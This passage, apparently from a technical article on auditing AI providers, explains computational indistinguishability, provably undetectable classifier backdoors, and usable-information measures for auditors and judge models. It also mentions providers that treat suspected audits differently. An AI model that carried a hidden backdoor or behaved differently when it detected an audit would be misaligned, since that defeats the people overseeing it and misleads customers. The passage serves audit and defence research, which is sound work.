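A provider might also treat suspected audits differently from other requests. This is one reason to use prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, as Zhu and colleagues do. They had not yet tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

### Differences that no efficient test can find

An auditor who knows both policies exactly might still be unable to tell them apart, because the calculation could be too hard to carry out. Suppose the reference policy returns 512 truly random bits. The changed policy takes a secret, random 256-bit seed and stretches it to 512 bits with a good pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random. It can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2⁵¹² possible strings, so KL(changed ‖ reference) is at least 177 nats. An auditor with unlimited computing power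 could try every seed and would almost certainly identify the policy from a single string. In practice, nobody could try that many seeds, and no practical shortcut is known for a good generator.

Cryptographers call two such families of distributions *computationally indistinguishable*. Let *n* measure the size of the problem, such as the length of the seed, and let *A* be any test whose running time grows no faster than some power of *n*. The condition is that

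$$\big|\Pr_{P_n}[A\text{ flags}]-\Pr_{Q_n}[A\text{ flags}]\big|$$

shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *n*. Total variation is the largest such difference over all tests, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe. It can therefore be close to 1 while every practical test does barely better than guessing.

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

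In this case, the two models disagree on some inputs, and a single answer to any of those inputs would expose the difference, but finding such an input is computationally too hard for the auditor. The trapdoor argument in Srivastava's work on rare triggers relies on a similar obstacle.

For certain simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a tester with the complete weights and training data can't efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. White-box access therefore doesn't guarantee detection, although it removes every limit that comes from the interface.

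The theorems show that such models can exist, not that anyone has deployed one, and the strongest results don't cover today's large language models. The theorems also allow defences that don't depend on detection. For example, a customer could verify that the provider trained the model correctly, or add random noise to inputs so that small alterations lose their effect. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse both defences and find that neither gives complete protection.

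KL divergence can't describe what an auditor with limited computing power will achieve. In *Computational relative entropy*, Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2025) define a replacement for quantum states as the best rate at which the miss probability can fall when the number of samples and the amount of computation can grow only polynomially with the problem's size. They prove a version of Stein's lemma for it. Two distributions that no efficient test can separate give the same value of this measure, however large their ordinary divergence. But the theory describes how difficulty grows with size, so an auditor can't use it to work out how many queries to send.

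### Usable information

Unlike ideal observers, limited ones can also benefit from processing the data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans. But a human reader learns a lot from the plain version and nothing from the encrypted one.

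To measure this, they specify a family $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules that the observer can use. In an audit, let *Y* be the policy that is running and *X* the response. The *usable information* is the improvement in the observer's best predictions of *Y* from seeing *X*:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\ln f[\varnothing](Y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\ln f[X](Y)\big].$$

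Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that rule *f* assigns to the true policy given the response, and $f[\varnothing](Y)$ is the probability it assigns with no input. If the family contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information and obeys the data processing inequality. With a smaller family, processing the response can increase usable information.

Suppose an auditor asks a model for a company's yearly result. Each answer contains a calculation that ends in a profit or a loss, followed by a one-word summary, "profit" or "loss". Under both policies, profit and loss are equally common in the calculations, and also in the summaries. The summary agrees with the calculation 90% of the time under the reference policy and 10% of the time under the changed policy.

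A simple classifier that adds up a weight for each part of the answer gets zero usable information from these answers if the two policies are equally likely beforehand, because neither part favours either policy on its own. If an extra step first checks whether the summary agrees with the calculation and passes on only the result, the same kind of classifier gets 0.368 nats of usable information per answer. The mutual information was already 0.368 nats before this step, which only put the existing evidence into a form the classifier could use.

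*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which data can carry a lot of information about a quantity but very little that a linear predictor can use.

A judge model that reasons before giving its verdict can also help an auditor by turning complicated patterns in the text into simple ones. For example, it might recompute a total, compare two passages or check whether an argument supports its conclusion. Such a judge may outperform a small classifier on the same responses, even where the classifier does no better than chance, as happened with Cai and colleagues' quantized models. But by the data processing inequality, it can't outperform the best possible test on those responses.

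The advantage also depends on the auditor's existing tools. If the auditor can already run every efficient test, adding an efficient processing step doesn't help, because the step and the test that follows it together form another efficient test. Real auditors have only a handful of classifiers and judges, so a new way of processing the responses can improve detection.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is very hard to measure for text. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family of rules isn't too complex, an estimate from enough labelled examples will be close to the true value. To label examples, an auditor needs responses known to come from each policy, which are available for a suspected substitute but not for an unknown change. The responses contain at least as much evidence as the estimate indicates, so a low estimate may only mean that the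 auditor needs a better judge.
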